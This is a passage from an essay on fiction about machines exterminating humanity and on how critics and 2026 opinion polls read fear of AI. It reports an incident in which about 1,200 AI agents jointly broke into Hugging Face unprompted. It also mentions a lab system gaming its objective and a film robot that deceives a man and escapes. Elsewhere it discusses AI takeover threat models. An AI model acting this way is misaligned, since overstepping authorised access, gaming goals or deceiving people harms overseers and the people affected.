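On 17 March 2009, three days before the last episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, the United Nations and the series' television channel held a discussion in the chamber of the Economic and Social Council. It covered human rights, terrorism, children in armed conflict, and reconciliation between civilisations and faiths. *'Battlestar Galactica' Takes Over United Nations ... Really* (Hsu, 2009) describes placards on the delegates' desks bearing the names of the Twelve Colonies. Craig Mokhiber, a UN human rights official, jokingly scolded Mary McDonnell, who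 played Roslin, for waterboarding. His colleague Robert Orr said of lines in the New Caprica episodes, in which humans carry out suicide bombings, "I've heard these words from people before, and they weren't actors."

At a follow-up event in Los Angeles, which ScriptPhD's *Hi-Fi Sci-Fi* transcribed, Mokhiber argued that societies define some people as "the other" in order to destroy them, and that anyone can be a Cylon or a colonist at different times. He also insisted that the ban on torture has no exceptions, a firmer position than the writers had wanted to take.

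None of the four themes concerned artificial intelligence. The diplomats treated the Cylons as stand-ins for human enemies, as Moore mostly had.

### Is space a refuge?

The fleet survives because it was away from the planets when the bombs fell. The game *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, tells a bleaker story about people who leave Earth. In the 2060s, military robots that copy themselves and feed on living things escape human control and strip the Earth of life. Far Zenith, a group of very rich people, flees to the star Sirius, 8.6 light-years away, and its members learn to live for centuries. On Earth, a second AI, GAIA, slowly restores the air, the plants and eventually people.

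The colonists at Sirius then build Nemesis, the machine that destroys their colony. A few of them escape to Earth, a thousand years after they left it. Nemesis is following them, so they plan to steal a copy of GAIA, flee again and use it to make another planet habitable. Leaving Earth had saved them from the first machine, but it could not protect them from Nemesis, because they had taken along the skills and the vanity that produced it.

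In 2012 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made a similar point to Elon Musk after a tour of the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to a New York Times story retold by Business Insider, Musk said a Mars colony would let humanity escape the dangers of living on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as artificial intelligence didn't come along too. Musk, who reportedly hadn't thought of that risk, was speechless, and he later invested in DeepMind.

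Hassabis had the stronger argument. A hostile program could send itself as data from Earth to any computer on Mars that would run it. The signal would take about three to 22 minutes to arrive, while people need months to get there. A colony that makes its own air and water would depend on many computers to stay alive. It could refuse all software from Earth, but then it would have to write its own and might build a dangerous machine itself, as Far Zenith did.

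Toby Ord argued in 2020 that a second planet helps most against disasters that strike planets independently, such as asteroid impacts. It helps hardly at all against a misaligned AI, which would probably reach every settlement if it overran one. Mars might still protect people from some of the weapons an AI could use, since a plague or a ruined climate on Earth wouldn't spread there. Like RAND's isolated communities, the colonists would then survive until the AI attacked them.

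More recent remarks from DeepMind leave the question open. Hassabis told Wired in 2025 that AI could bring a golden age, and Fortune (2025) reported that he expects it to include exploring the galaxy. But he was describing what could happen if everything goes well, and people would need a refuge if it didn't. In August 2026 his colleague Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that nobody can really predict the future, and that she cares less about which planet people will live on in twenty years than about using AI to solve problems on this one. Her priority makes sense if leaving Earth wouldn't protect people from the danger.

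### Four kinds of ending

| Ending | Work | What happens, and at what price |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | *Legends of Dune* | Humans defeat Omnius after atomic raids that also kill billions of its human slaves. |
| Destruction | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Pham Nuwen destroys the Blight, and trillions of people who relied on faster-than-light technology die. |
| Destruction | *The Forge of God* and *Anvil of Stars* | Earth's orphans destroy the star system they blame, with everyone living there. |
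| Destruction | *Hyperion* series | People break the TechnoCore's hold by giving up its gateways and later its gift of resurrection. |
| Destruction | Inhibitors series | Humans beat back the wolves, then lose their worlds to a runaway terraforming machine of human origin. |
| Truce or merger | *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) | A truce collapses within minutes, and the survivors settle beside rebel Cylons without their technology. |
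| Truce or merger | *Hunters* and *Sandworms of Dune* | One man takes over the machines and rules both sides, though neither side elected him. |
| Truce or merger | *Mass Effect* | The player chooses between destruction, control and merger, each at a heavy cost. |
| Flight | *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) | The fleet is still running at the end, and a short-lived sequel brings it, and the Cylon threat, to Earth in 1980. |
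| Flight | Galactic Center series | The Bishops lose their planet for good and find shelter near a black hole. |
| Flight | *Scattered Hopes* | A successful player reaches the *Galactica*, whose own flight goes on. |
| No end | *Berserker* series | Each victory saves some worlds, and the machines come back. |
| No end | *Horizon Forbidden West* | The heroine defeats the last colonists while Nemesis is still on its way. |
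| No end | *The Wandering Earth II* | Three hundred astronauts die to save the Earth, and MOSS remains in place. |

The works that end with the machine's destruction take the survivors' right to live for granted, and in most of them other people suffer for it. The slaves on Omnius's planets had no say in the raids that killed them. In the last battle, Omnius surrounds itself with human hostages, and Abulurd Harkonnen, the officer who refuses to fire through them, is remembered as a coward. The trillions who die in Vinge's novel had no say either. Simmons is fairer, because the people who win freedom from the TechnoCore are largely the ones who have to live without what it gave them.

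In the stories about fleeing survivors, people don't have to earn the right to live. Benford's Bishops steal, quarrel and keep moving, and their claim to life is that they want it, which is equally true of the mechs' other victims. Saberhagen's version is simpler still because berserkers kill everything, so being alive is enough to put a creature on the right side. *The Wandering Earth II* gives its astronauts the clearest moral credit, then undercuts it with MOSS's confession.

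Only Moore's *Battlestar Galactica* makes worthiness the main issue. Solove and colleagues quoted the line "one must be worthy of survival", which they had heard described as the show's creed. In the third season the fleet gets a chance to win outright. It captures Cylons dying of a disease to which humans are immune, and the officers realise that if the prisoners die near a ship that receives the minds of dead Cylons, the infection could spread to their whole species. Roslin orders the plan carried out. Moore said that she has to think of the Cylons as mere machines before she can contemplate genocide. Adama hesitates, and Karl Agathon, an officer with a Cylon wife, disobeys and stops the plan by killing the prisoners early, so the war goes on.

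The end of the war in *Battlestar Galactica* has little to do with merit. Cavil, who leads the hostile Cylons, agrees to leave humanity alone forever in exchange for the lost technology of resurrection. To hand it over, five Cylons who have lived among the humans must briefly share their memories, and one of them, Galen Tyrol, discovers that another murdered his wife. He strangles the killer, and the shooting starts again. Then a rock hits a drifting craft, its dead pilot's hand falls on a switch, and the craft's missiles knock the Cylon base into a black hole. The characters see God's work in this. Viewers who don't will see two peoples who could not keep a truce and a war that ended by lucky accident.

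The survivors reach our Earth, where primitive humans already live. They send their ships into the Sun and scatter across the continents with basic supplies. In the final scene, set 150,000 years later in New York, scientists have found the bones of Hera, Agathon's daughter by a Cylon mother. They have identified her as "mitochondrial Eve", the woman from whom everyone alive descends through an unbroken line of mothers. Every living person in the story therefore has a Cylon ancestor, so neither side can be said to have won.

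About 38,000 people gave up medicine, metal tools and writing in the hope that their descendants would not build another race of slaves. The series closes with pictures of real modern robots. The settlers had delayed the next machines by 150,000 years, but they had also thrown away every record from which their descendants could have learned what happened the last time.

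## How scholars and critics read the fears in the stories

The diplomats who discussed *Battlestar Galactica* at the United Nations treated the Cylons as stand-ins for human enemies. Scholars and critics also often read killer machines as stand-ins, but they disagree about what the machines represent. Their most common answers are slaves, weapons, hidden enemies, successors and corporations.

Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English version of his 1920 Czech play, gives some support to all five. In the play, a company on a remote island makes artificial workers called Robots out of a chemical imitation of living matter. Within ten years factories and armies everywhere depend on them, and people have stopped having children. Helena, the general manager's wife, hopes that Robots with souls will not hate people, so she persuades the scientist Dr Gall to secretly alter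 a few hundred. The altered Robots start a revolt and issue a leaflet ordering Robots everywhere to "kill all mankind", spare the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

The managers, besieged in their house, dream of escaping by sea. One of them imagines "a little State with one ship" that could reconquer the world in a few hundred years, which is close to the plot of *Battlestar Galactica*. But the Robots have already taken the ship. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Their victory may not last, since Helena has burned the instructions for making Robots and even the best ones wear out in about twenty years. At the end two of Gall's Robots fall in love, and Alquist sees them as a new Adam and Eve.

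### The slave who revolts

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed, according to Popular Science's *The first 'robots' were made of flesh and bone*. Domin, the general manager, wants to turn humanity into an aristocracy that lives off "millions of mechanical slaves". Radius, the Robot who later leads the revolt, refuses to work. He tells Helena that he wants no master and that he wants to be master over people.

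The literary scholar Kanta Dihal places this scene in a long history of slave revolts. Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) compares *R.U.R.* with the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, and argues that thinking machines might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. Henrickson (2020), reviewing the book that contains the chapter, quotes Dihal's conclusion that the uprising story "is not about the technology itself". The story comes from much older accounts of people who used other intelligent people as tools.

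The idea of a slave revolt fits the Cylons of 2003, whose makers had used them as slaves. It explains extermination less well, because a slave who wants freedom has no need to kill every free person on every planet. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) explains the difficulty through the philosopher Hegel, who thought that a master needs a living slave to recognise him as master. Radius wants to rule human beings but then has them all killed, leaving no one to rule. Omnius, with its billions of human slaves, comes closer to what Radius wanted.

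Kinyon also found that the English version leaves out a second Robot leader, Damon, who is ready to sacrifice himself for the other Robots, and gives some of his lines to Radius. For English-speaking audiences, this made the revolt look more like one Robot's hunger for power than it does in the Czech version.

### The weapon that escapes command

Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* just after the First World War, whose mechanical and chemical weapons had appalled him, although critics usually connect runaway weapons with the Cold War. In the play, Gall says that old Europe committed a crime by teaching the Robots to fight. Čapek told a London magazine that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands".

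After 1945, the atomic bomb became the obvious comparison. According to Oxford University Press (2018), newspapers called a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Skynet controls nuclear missiles, and the berserkers began as one side's ultimate weapon. Saberhagen denied that his machines stood for technology, but readers can still see the bomb in them.

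The comparison with nuclear war explains the attack that opens these stories much better than the centuries of pursuit that follow, because a nuclear war would be over in hours or days and missiles don't pursue refugees. The comparison is also politically weak, because a story in which "we" lose control of the weapons treats the people who own them and the people they threaten as one group. Most people alive during the Cold War had never controlled a missile, and few of the refugees in the *Galactica*'s fleet can have had any say in building the Cylons.

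### The enemy at home

The remade *Battlestar Galactica* began two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its parallels with the years that followed are deliberate. Some of its Cylons pass as human, and anyone could be one without knowing it. Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, observes that this blurs the line between friend and foe in *Terminator won't save us*, an article for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG.

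Infiltrators were common long before 2001, though the attacks that year explain why a television audience might have found the theme urgent in 2003. The killing machines in Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) pose as a wounded soldier and a lost child, and the first Terminator (1984) wears human flesh. In *R.U.R.*, Helena learns of the order to exterminate humanity from the Robots in her own kitchen.

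A human spy could spread the same suspicion through the fleet that a hidden Cylon does, like the "goodlife" in Saberhagen's stories. Critics learn from the hidden Cylon how frightened people treat one another, but this doesn't apply to Reynolds's Inhibitors, which never impersonate anyone.

### The successor

In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), as Aberystwyth University summarises it, philosophers persuade a nation to destroy its machines before they can develop consciousness and replace people. Frank Herbert's Butlerian Jihad has the same policy and carries Butler's name. Similarly, Gall tells Helena that so many Robots are coming off the production line that "people are becoming superfluous". The newspapers that worried about Turing's computers also predicted that people would end up as button-pushers serving machines, or die out as "victims of their own brain products".

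For a while, the fear of losing jobs to machines displaced the fear of revolt. The historian Tobias Higbie's *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (2012) follows the robot through American and European culture between the wars. Čapek's Robots were flesh and stood for rebellious workers. By the 1930s, with millions out of work, cartoonists and journalists increasingly portrayed the robot as a metal machine that took people's jobs.

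Machines could replace humanity without killing anyone. In Čapek's R.U.R., the Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and no more children are being born, so the Robots could have outlasted humanity if they had kept the means of making new Robots. Čapek has them attack because he needed a siege for his third act. Stories about long wars in space also turn a slow replacement into murder, which gives the survivors someone to fight.

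### The corporation that never stops growing

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang's essay "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", published in BuzzFeed News in December 2017, starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries and that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth regardless of what it destroys, and that executives who fear such a machine are imagining their own kind of business.

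*R.U.R.* could almost illustrate this argument. Universities petition the company to make fewer Robots, but the shareholders refuse. Governments want more soldiers, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. Gall believes that people would stone anyone who demanded a halt. When news of the revolt arrives, Domin plans to open a factory in every country to make "National Robots" that will hate one another and so never unite. Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends, while Busman, the commercial manager, blames demand. Busman dies on an electrified fence while trying to bribe the Robots with half a billion in banknotes and cheques.

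Čapek doesn't blame only the company, however. Domin insists that he didn't care about dividends and wanted to free people from drudgery. Helena acted out of kindness and Gall out of scientific curiosity. Together they did more to cause the revolt than any shareholder, although Busman thinks the number of Robots made it inevitable.

Chiang's comparison of AI to companies fits Benford's mechs best among the machine wars, since they take over a planet for its resources and treat its people as pests. It fits the berserkers poorly, because a company gains nothing by killing its last customers. People who worry about AI also have a good reply to Chiang, which is that a fear can come from experience with companies and still be right about machines. If governments struggle to restrain companies that depend on human staff and must answer to courts, they would find it even harder to restrain a superintelligence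 that was just as greedy.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted these fears differently. Their *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. In each pair, people hope for what a machine could do under their control and fear what it might do outside it. *Scary Robots*, a study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal from the same year, explains the pairs one by one. The examples in the table come from stories about the machine wars.

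| Hope | Matching fear | Example from the machine wars |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy | Inhumanity: people lose themselves and become more like machines | Far Zenith's failed digital copies of its members become Nemesis |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | The Colonies build the Cylons to make life easier |
| Gratification: AI satisfies every desire | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | Tu Hengyu loads his dead daughter's mind into the computer that becomes MOSS |
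| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: that power turns against them | The berserkers destroy their builders as well as the enemy |

An extermination war is an extreme form of what Cave and Dihal call uprising. Their scheme only requires computers to become more powerful than people, so Omnius's slave empire would count too. Cave and Dihal pair each hope with its own fear, but in these stories all four hopes can lead to extermination. For example, the Colonies wanted ease and Far Zenith wanted eternal life, and both created machines that tried to kill them.

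Alien machines fit the scheme less well. The people hiding from the Inhibitors never hoped for anything from them, and another species made the decisions a billion years earlier. The hopes Cave and Dihal describe also belong to particular people. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds with a gendered reading of them. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, researcher Beth Singler complains that most AI stories are "written for and by young, white men". Gall's conduct gives her complaint some support. He models a beautiful Robot on his employer's wife, then calls the Robot a failure because she is no good for work.

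### Metaphor or forecast?

Isabella Hermann argues in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024) that it is a mistake to read these stories as predictions. She says that Skynet and the machine ruler of *The Matrix* stand for systems of power that nobody can oppose or hold to account. One of her examples is the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which replaces the novel's human rulers with an AI called Indra. She suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would likewise turn the court into an inscrutable computer. Both stories are about unaccountable power, and AI is the current way of picturing it.

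Other critics make the same case about smaller stories. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical film whose hero must overcome his prejudice against household robots, and concludes that it would really be about underprivileged humans. Čapek might have agreed, since he told critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a new translation, describes the anxiety behind the word "robot" as a fear that humanlike machines will turn into machinelike humans.

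Some of these critics think reading the stories literally does harm. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction and blames literal readings of that fiction for damaging the world. Hermann worries that robots with red eyes distract people from existing problems, such as police software that learns from biased records. Gabriel Recchia, whose chapter Henrickson discusses, contrasts the machines that rebel on screen with the way AI goes wrong in a laboratory, where a system told to keep a pancake off the floor might throw it as high as possible to keep it in the air longest.

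Hermann is persuasive about what many writers are doing. But a writer can use a machine as a metaphor and still describe something that later happens, so her argument cannot show that the danger is unreal. Her article for the Berlin institute also claims that actual AI is a technical tool with none of the qualities of fictional AI. That claim is harder to defend now. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion from September 2026, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel recalls the break-in at Hugging Face and says that some 1,200 AI agents worked together on it, although nobody had told them to. Recchia's pancake example fits that incident better than Skynet does, because the agents were pursuing a task and not a grudge, but they were still doing more than a passive tool does.

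The NPR discussion also shows how naturally people read these films as forecasts. Scott Detrow, one of the network's hosts, says of giving AI too much power, "friends, we saw the movie", meaning *The Terminator*. Brumfiel is more cautious and doesn't expect that scenario yet. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose makers knew they were a bad idea but feared that somebody else would build them first. The film that frightens him most is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust, escapes and leaves him locked in to die. The audience realises only in the last minutes that it never knew what she was thinking. The long-war stories rarely create that uncertainty, because a character such as the Catalyst or Ummon eventually explains the machines' thinking.

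### Monsters, and the comfort of being hunted

Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies monster theory to AI. The literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out the theory in 1996 in seven theses about why societies invent monsters. One thesis is that the monster always escapes. Tlili applies it to AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not foresee, but the thesis describes the berserkers just as well, since they come back after every defeat. Another thesis is that fear of a monster is really fear of oneself. Tlili writes that an AI system that discriminates reflects the people whose behaviour it learned from.

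The theses are so broad that they would also fit vampires or the Borg. They help explain why people imagine machines as monsters, but not why this one spends centuries chasing a few ships.

The novelist Toby Weston argues in *Hatred Is Still Attention* (2026), a guest essay on a science fiction website, that stories of extermination flatter their audience. "If they hunt us, we matter," he writes. He finds it more disturbing to imagine machines that solve most problems, treat people fairly well and gradually lose interest. After enough centuries, humanity would be a layer of concrete, plastics and chicken bones in the ground. Writers avoid this future partly because competent machines ruin plots, since there is no scene if the ship's computer has already repaired the oxygen system.

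Weston's argument explains why a machine with a galaxy to exploit would bother with a few thousand refugees, a question the plots themselves answer poorly. Benford seems to have felt the same need for a motive when he added the Mantis to his otherwise indifferent mechs. Reynolds flatters his readers less, since his Inhibitors have no special opinion of humanity and treat it as they treated the Amarantin and everyone before them.

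But Weston jumps from hatred to a broadly kind indifference and leaves out the kind that worries AI safety researchers, in which machines use up what people need to live. He also offers no evidence that readers enjoy stories about being hunted because they find them flattering.

### Chinese and Japanese machines

People who compare cultures often say that Americans picture robots as the Terminator, while the Japanese picture them as Astro Boy, the kind-hearted robot child Osamu Tezuka created in 1952. The usual explanation is that objects can have spirits in Shinto and some Buddhist traditions, so a thinking machine seems less unnatural.

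The contrast is fair for the most famous characters but not for the fiction more widely. Tezuka also drew *Phoenix: Future* (1967), in which the computers that govern rival cities quarrel and start a nuclear war that wipes out humanity. In Tsutomu Nihei's comic *Blame!* (1997–2003), an automated security force kills people throughout an endless artificial structure because they lack the gene that identifies authorised users. In Asato Asato's novel series *86* (from 2017), armies of autonomous machines keep fighting after the empire that built them has fallen, much as berserkers do. Religious tradition may have made Japanese writers comfortable with robots, but some of them still imagined dangerous machines.

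In China, the best-known story of extermination between the stars is Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy (2006–2010), whose killers are living aliens who reason much like those in *The Killing Star*. Nummi's master's thesis, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (2022), examines two gentler stories, one by Fei Dao about a robot that likes to tell tall tales, and one by Xia Jia that weaves Alan Turing's life together with that of a woman living among companion robots. Neither is about a machine war. But two stories are too few to generalize from, and MOSS, the computer in one of China's most expensive films, is as ruthless as the computers in American science fiction.

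National traditions also borrow from one another. Higbie reports that the Czech play *R.U.R.* soon reached Japan, where it became a film. Tlili, writing in Beijing, takes examples of machines that plan human extinction from Hollywood. Writers now share a stock of machine villains, so a Chinese or Japanese one may draw more on *The Terminator* than on local philosophy.

Cave and Dihal drew their four pairs from English-language Western stories, and the book Henrickson reviews has the same bias, so neither can show how that tradition differs from others. The safest conclusion is that friendly robots have been more prominent in Japanese popular culture than in Hollywood, and that Japan and China both have stories about killer machines too.

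### One play, opposite readings

All these interpretations rest on the text, the author's remarks or the history of the time, and they can establish only what a story could mean, not what audiences took from it. These can differ greatly, as Higbie found in his study of *R.U.R.*, for which he collected reviews from people who had seen or read the play and drew opposite lessons from it.

Mainstream American reviewers of *R.U.R.* tended to side with the human characters. John Corbin of the New York Times thought the true enemy of civilisation was the "mechanized human being", stunted by factory work. A reader in Brooklyn took the play as a warning against giving workers libraries and community centres, which would only make them want better things. The labour press sympathised with the Robots. The electrical workers' journal reported cheerfully that they had "rebelled, formed a union, took over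 the world". Rosa Knuuti, writing for the radical Industrial Workers of the World, read the extermination as the overthrow of the ruling class, whose members she took to be the "people" the Robots kill.

Nobody could have predicted this division from the script alone, and reviewers are only a small, vocal part of an audience. When *R.U.R.* played to Czech immigrants in Chicago in October 1922, a local Czech newspaper reported that they sat "breathlessly and in almost sepulchral silence" until five past midnight, but not what they thought the Robots stood for.

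## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about audiences

Nobody asked the Czech audience of *R.U.R.* in Chicago in 1922 what had frightened them, but pollsters now often ask people what they fear from AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% not concerned at all.

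Roser (2026) discusses this figure in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, which compares five American surveys about AI for the website Our World in Data. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited sample the same question. In all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

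Roser concludes from the Quinnipiac figure that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is a fair reading, but the belief is weak because the question contains both "could" and "potentially". Someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

Other polls asked for a firmer judgement. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post offered "high risk" as an answer. *Politico* commissioned a mid-September poll whose scale ran up to near certainty, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers of the 2,064 Americans surveyed. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a summer poll for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely.

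| Poll of Americans in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| *Politico*, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| *Politico*, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News and Washington Post, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
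| The Argument, May and June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico*, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Poll results differ much less than the headlines about them suggest. When polls offer a strong answer that stops short of near certainty, about a quarter to two-fifths of Americans choose it. Roughly another third choose a milder answer.

People also tend to worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk to jobs, about twice the share for extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, the only one of the two dangers that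 resembles the plot of the machine wars.

Jain's poll shows that fear of extinction by AI has little effect on politics. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and roughly 2% thought it likely and named AI. So about one in thirteen of those who expect extinction named AI, hardly more than among voters overall. It would be too harsh to say the rest don't care, since someone may believe AI will kill everyone and still vote on rent and health care because no candidate seems able to do anything about AI.

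### Fear rises with the news

None of these polls asked respondents which films they had seen, so the figures can't show whether fiction played any part. The trend over time suggests that ChatGPT may have had more to do with the recent rise in concern than films did. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The stock of films about killer machines barely changed in 2023, but ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and millions of people had tried it.

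Opinion has also split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives didn't differ that much in the films they saw over those years, so news and party politics are more likely causes.

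People may also have had little need for films to learn about AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, Americans' main sources of information on AI included social media, traditional news and science communicators. But films can still shape how people understand the news.

Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the *Politico* poll, also gives results for Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of these countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans.

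People in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most likely to expect AI to improve society, and people in the United States and Canada the least likely. Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll on general feelings about AI, in which positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Hollywood films reach nearly all of these countries, so watching them cannot by itself explain why Canadians are less hopeful than Nigerians.

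### Sixty students in Budapest

Polls show how many people are afraid of AI but very little about what those people picture. To find out, Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, held long interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They wanted the views of non-experts, so they excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

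The interviews lasted between half an hour and an hour. Each student imagined a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, however unlikely these futures seemed. Students were asked separately what they thought would probably happen, because a person can describe a robot war in detail without expecting one. An ordinary poll would not show this difference.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction before the interviewer brought it up. Only eight said the genre had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had referred to it themselves. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. About a third used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. For example, one answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a bad future.

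The bad futures were vivid. One student described a world in flames, with people fleeing and fighting a civil war against robots. Afterwards the robots might rule as dictators, and people might live in "smaller civilizations". He thought he had got this from a film but couldn't remember which. Of the answers Vicsek and Pinter quote, his is closest to the stories about scattered survivors, although his survivors stay on Earth.

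Other students imagined people becoming useless or growing estranged from one another. Uselessness, estrangement and uprising are three of the four fears that Cave and Dihal found in fiction. When the students described good futures, they talked mainly about ease, one of Cave and Dihal's four hopes. This is some evidence that these categories describe audiences as well as fiction, but it isn't independent evidence, because the students had grown up mostly with Western films.

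The good futures were much less developed than the bad ones. Students hoped for small improvements on the present, such as better health care and schools, smart homes, and robots to wash the dishes, and hardly anyone described a society that worked differently. Some borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of a film, before the trouble starts, and only a few named a film with a positive picture of AI. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

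Very few students took the films literally. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it enormously exaggerated some truth, and they placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more hopeful about AI.

In the first round, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which they didn't regard as real AI, so their ideas about the future often came mainly from films. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions, and relied less on films. Some students felt that a machine that could chat fluently made the old plots more believable, while others felt it showed how silly those plots were.

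### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Sixty students from one city cannot represent Hungary or the world, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge. The figure of 50 out of 60 also depends on the questions. People asked to imagine a terrible future with robots are likely to think of a film, because few have any other source to draw on. They might mention *The Terminator* far less often in a conversation about using AI at work.

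The change between the rounds could have causes other than ChatGPT. The students in the second round were different people, who had also lived through other events. The last interviews took place in February 2025, well over a year before the break-in at Hugging Face and the public warnings of 2026, so students today might not think the danger is a century away.

The cause of the imagination gap is also uncertain. One student thought bad futures were easier to imagine because they offer more drama, which is close to Bostrom's good-story bias. But bad futures may be easier to describe whatever films people have seen. One event is enough to ruin a world, whereas describing a good one means listing many small things that go right, which is dull. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving half of a group a hopeful story before asking everyone to describe a good future. If a shortage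 of hopeful stories causes the gap, the people who read one should do noticeably better.

Vicsek and Pinter favour backcasting, in which people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. This would give people practice at describing good futures whichever explanation is right.

### "Killer robots" and the order of questions

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment that tested whether this works, which they also summarised for the website Good Authority.

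Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have films in mind when asked about the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the label "killer robots" changed people's answers.

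The label made no difference, and the reminder had no effect across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered the film questions. This held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves.

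The experiment randomized who answered the film questions first, so it is good evidence about the effect of a reminder. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of watching films, because it did not randomize who had watched them. Both halves of the sample had also spent their lives in a country where almost everybody knows what the Terminator is, so finding no effect from a reminder is compatible with a large effect from decades of films.

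The sample size also limits the result. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone could make the halves differ by about six percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of three or four points, and a result that appears only among the keenest viewers is based on even fewer people.

### Do films make people afraid?

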